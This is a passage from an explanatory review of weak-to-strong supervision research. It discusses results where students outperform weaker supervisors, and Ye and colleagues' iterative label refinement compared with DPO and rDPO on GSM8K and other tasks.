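The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see the PGR of each, which is calculated from correct labels. A developer who had only weak labels couldn't choose between methods this way, so 0.97 probably overstates what weak labels can achieve alone. The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model. The method estimates how likely each label is to be wrong and combines that estimate with the student model's own predictions. Accuracy rose by half a point, which could be chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, so the best method may not have been tested on a model as large as Sonnet 4.

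These studies support the 2023 finding that students can outperform their supervisors, including on preference data. They provide much less evidence on whether larger students copy fewer errors. Goel and colleagues' students were all about the same size, Yao and colleagues used one size from each family, and Wen and colleagues ran their main experiments on a single pair of models. The evidence for a size trend therefore still comes mainly from the GPT-4 family, with small models' errors used in place of human errors.

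### Repairing the training answers

In the experiments so far, each label was short, such as a yes or no, the name of a class or a single chess move. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, had the weak supervisor write whole answers and also choose between pairs of answers, as people do in post-training. They tested four combinations:

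| Task | Supervisor | Student |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
| BIRD (database queries) | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 70B |
| SaferPaca (following instructions and refusing unsafe ones) | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B |

After supervised fine-tuning on the supervisor's answers, the students outperformed their supervisors in all four cases but did much worse than the same models trained on correct answers. Preference training with DPO on the supervisor's comparisons then added little or nothing. Ye and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off in setting the KL penalty. With a weak penalty, the student overoptimised against bad comparisons, while a strong penalty kept it too close to its starting point to unlearn the errors from fine-tuning.

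Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to repair the fine-tuning data:

1. Split the training examples in half and fine-tune one model on each half.
2. Have each model write new answers to the questions in the half it hasn't seen, so that it can't simply repeat memorised errors.
3. Ask the supervisor to choose between the old and new answer to each question.
4. Replace the old answer where the supervisor prefers the new one, starting with its most confident choices and changing at most 15% of the data.
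5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original pretrained model on the repaired data, and repeat.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K with the 2-billion-parameter supervisor. It includes rDPO, the version of DPO that corrects for random label flips.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| rDPO | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| Label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

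Refinement also beat DPO in the other three cases. The failure of rDPO fits the view that a small model's errors are too systematic for a correction designed for random flips. When Ye and colleagues replaced the supervisor's comparisons with perfect ones, DPO did improve the student, so bad comparisons were a large part of the problem.

Ye and colleagues argue that replacing old answers with new ones improves the data as long as the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time. That is true only if the new answers are at least as accurate as the old ones. Suppose 35% of the old answers and 40% of the new ones are right, independently of each other, and the supervisor picks correctly 60% of the time when exactly one is right. Accuracy then rises from 35% to about 42%. But if 80% of the old answers and only 50% of the new ones are right, the supervisor has to pick correctly at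 least 80% of the time to avoid making the data worse. The supervisor's comparisons are essential in either case. When Ye and colleagues replaced answers without them, performance fell on every task.

The study also included a version with paid workers, who had one to two minutes to answer each of 1,000 instructions and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. One worker, asked to explain random forest, a machine-learning method, described an unmapped forest in nature. Another worker later replaced that answer with the model's correct one. Over two rounds with Llama 3 70B, refinement improved the model faster than DPO did. DPO also improved the model in this study, but it either levelled off early or progressed slowly, depending on the strength of the penalty. The workers' comparisons seem to have been fairly reliable, because the instructions were easy to judge even in a hurry, so this version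 is better evidence that refinement can repair bad answers than that it can withstand bad comparisons.
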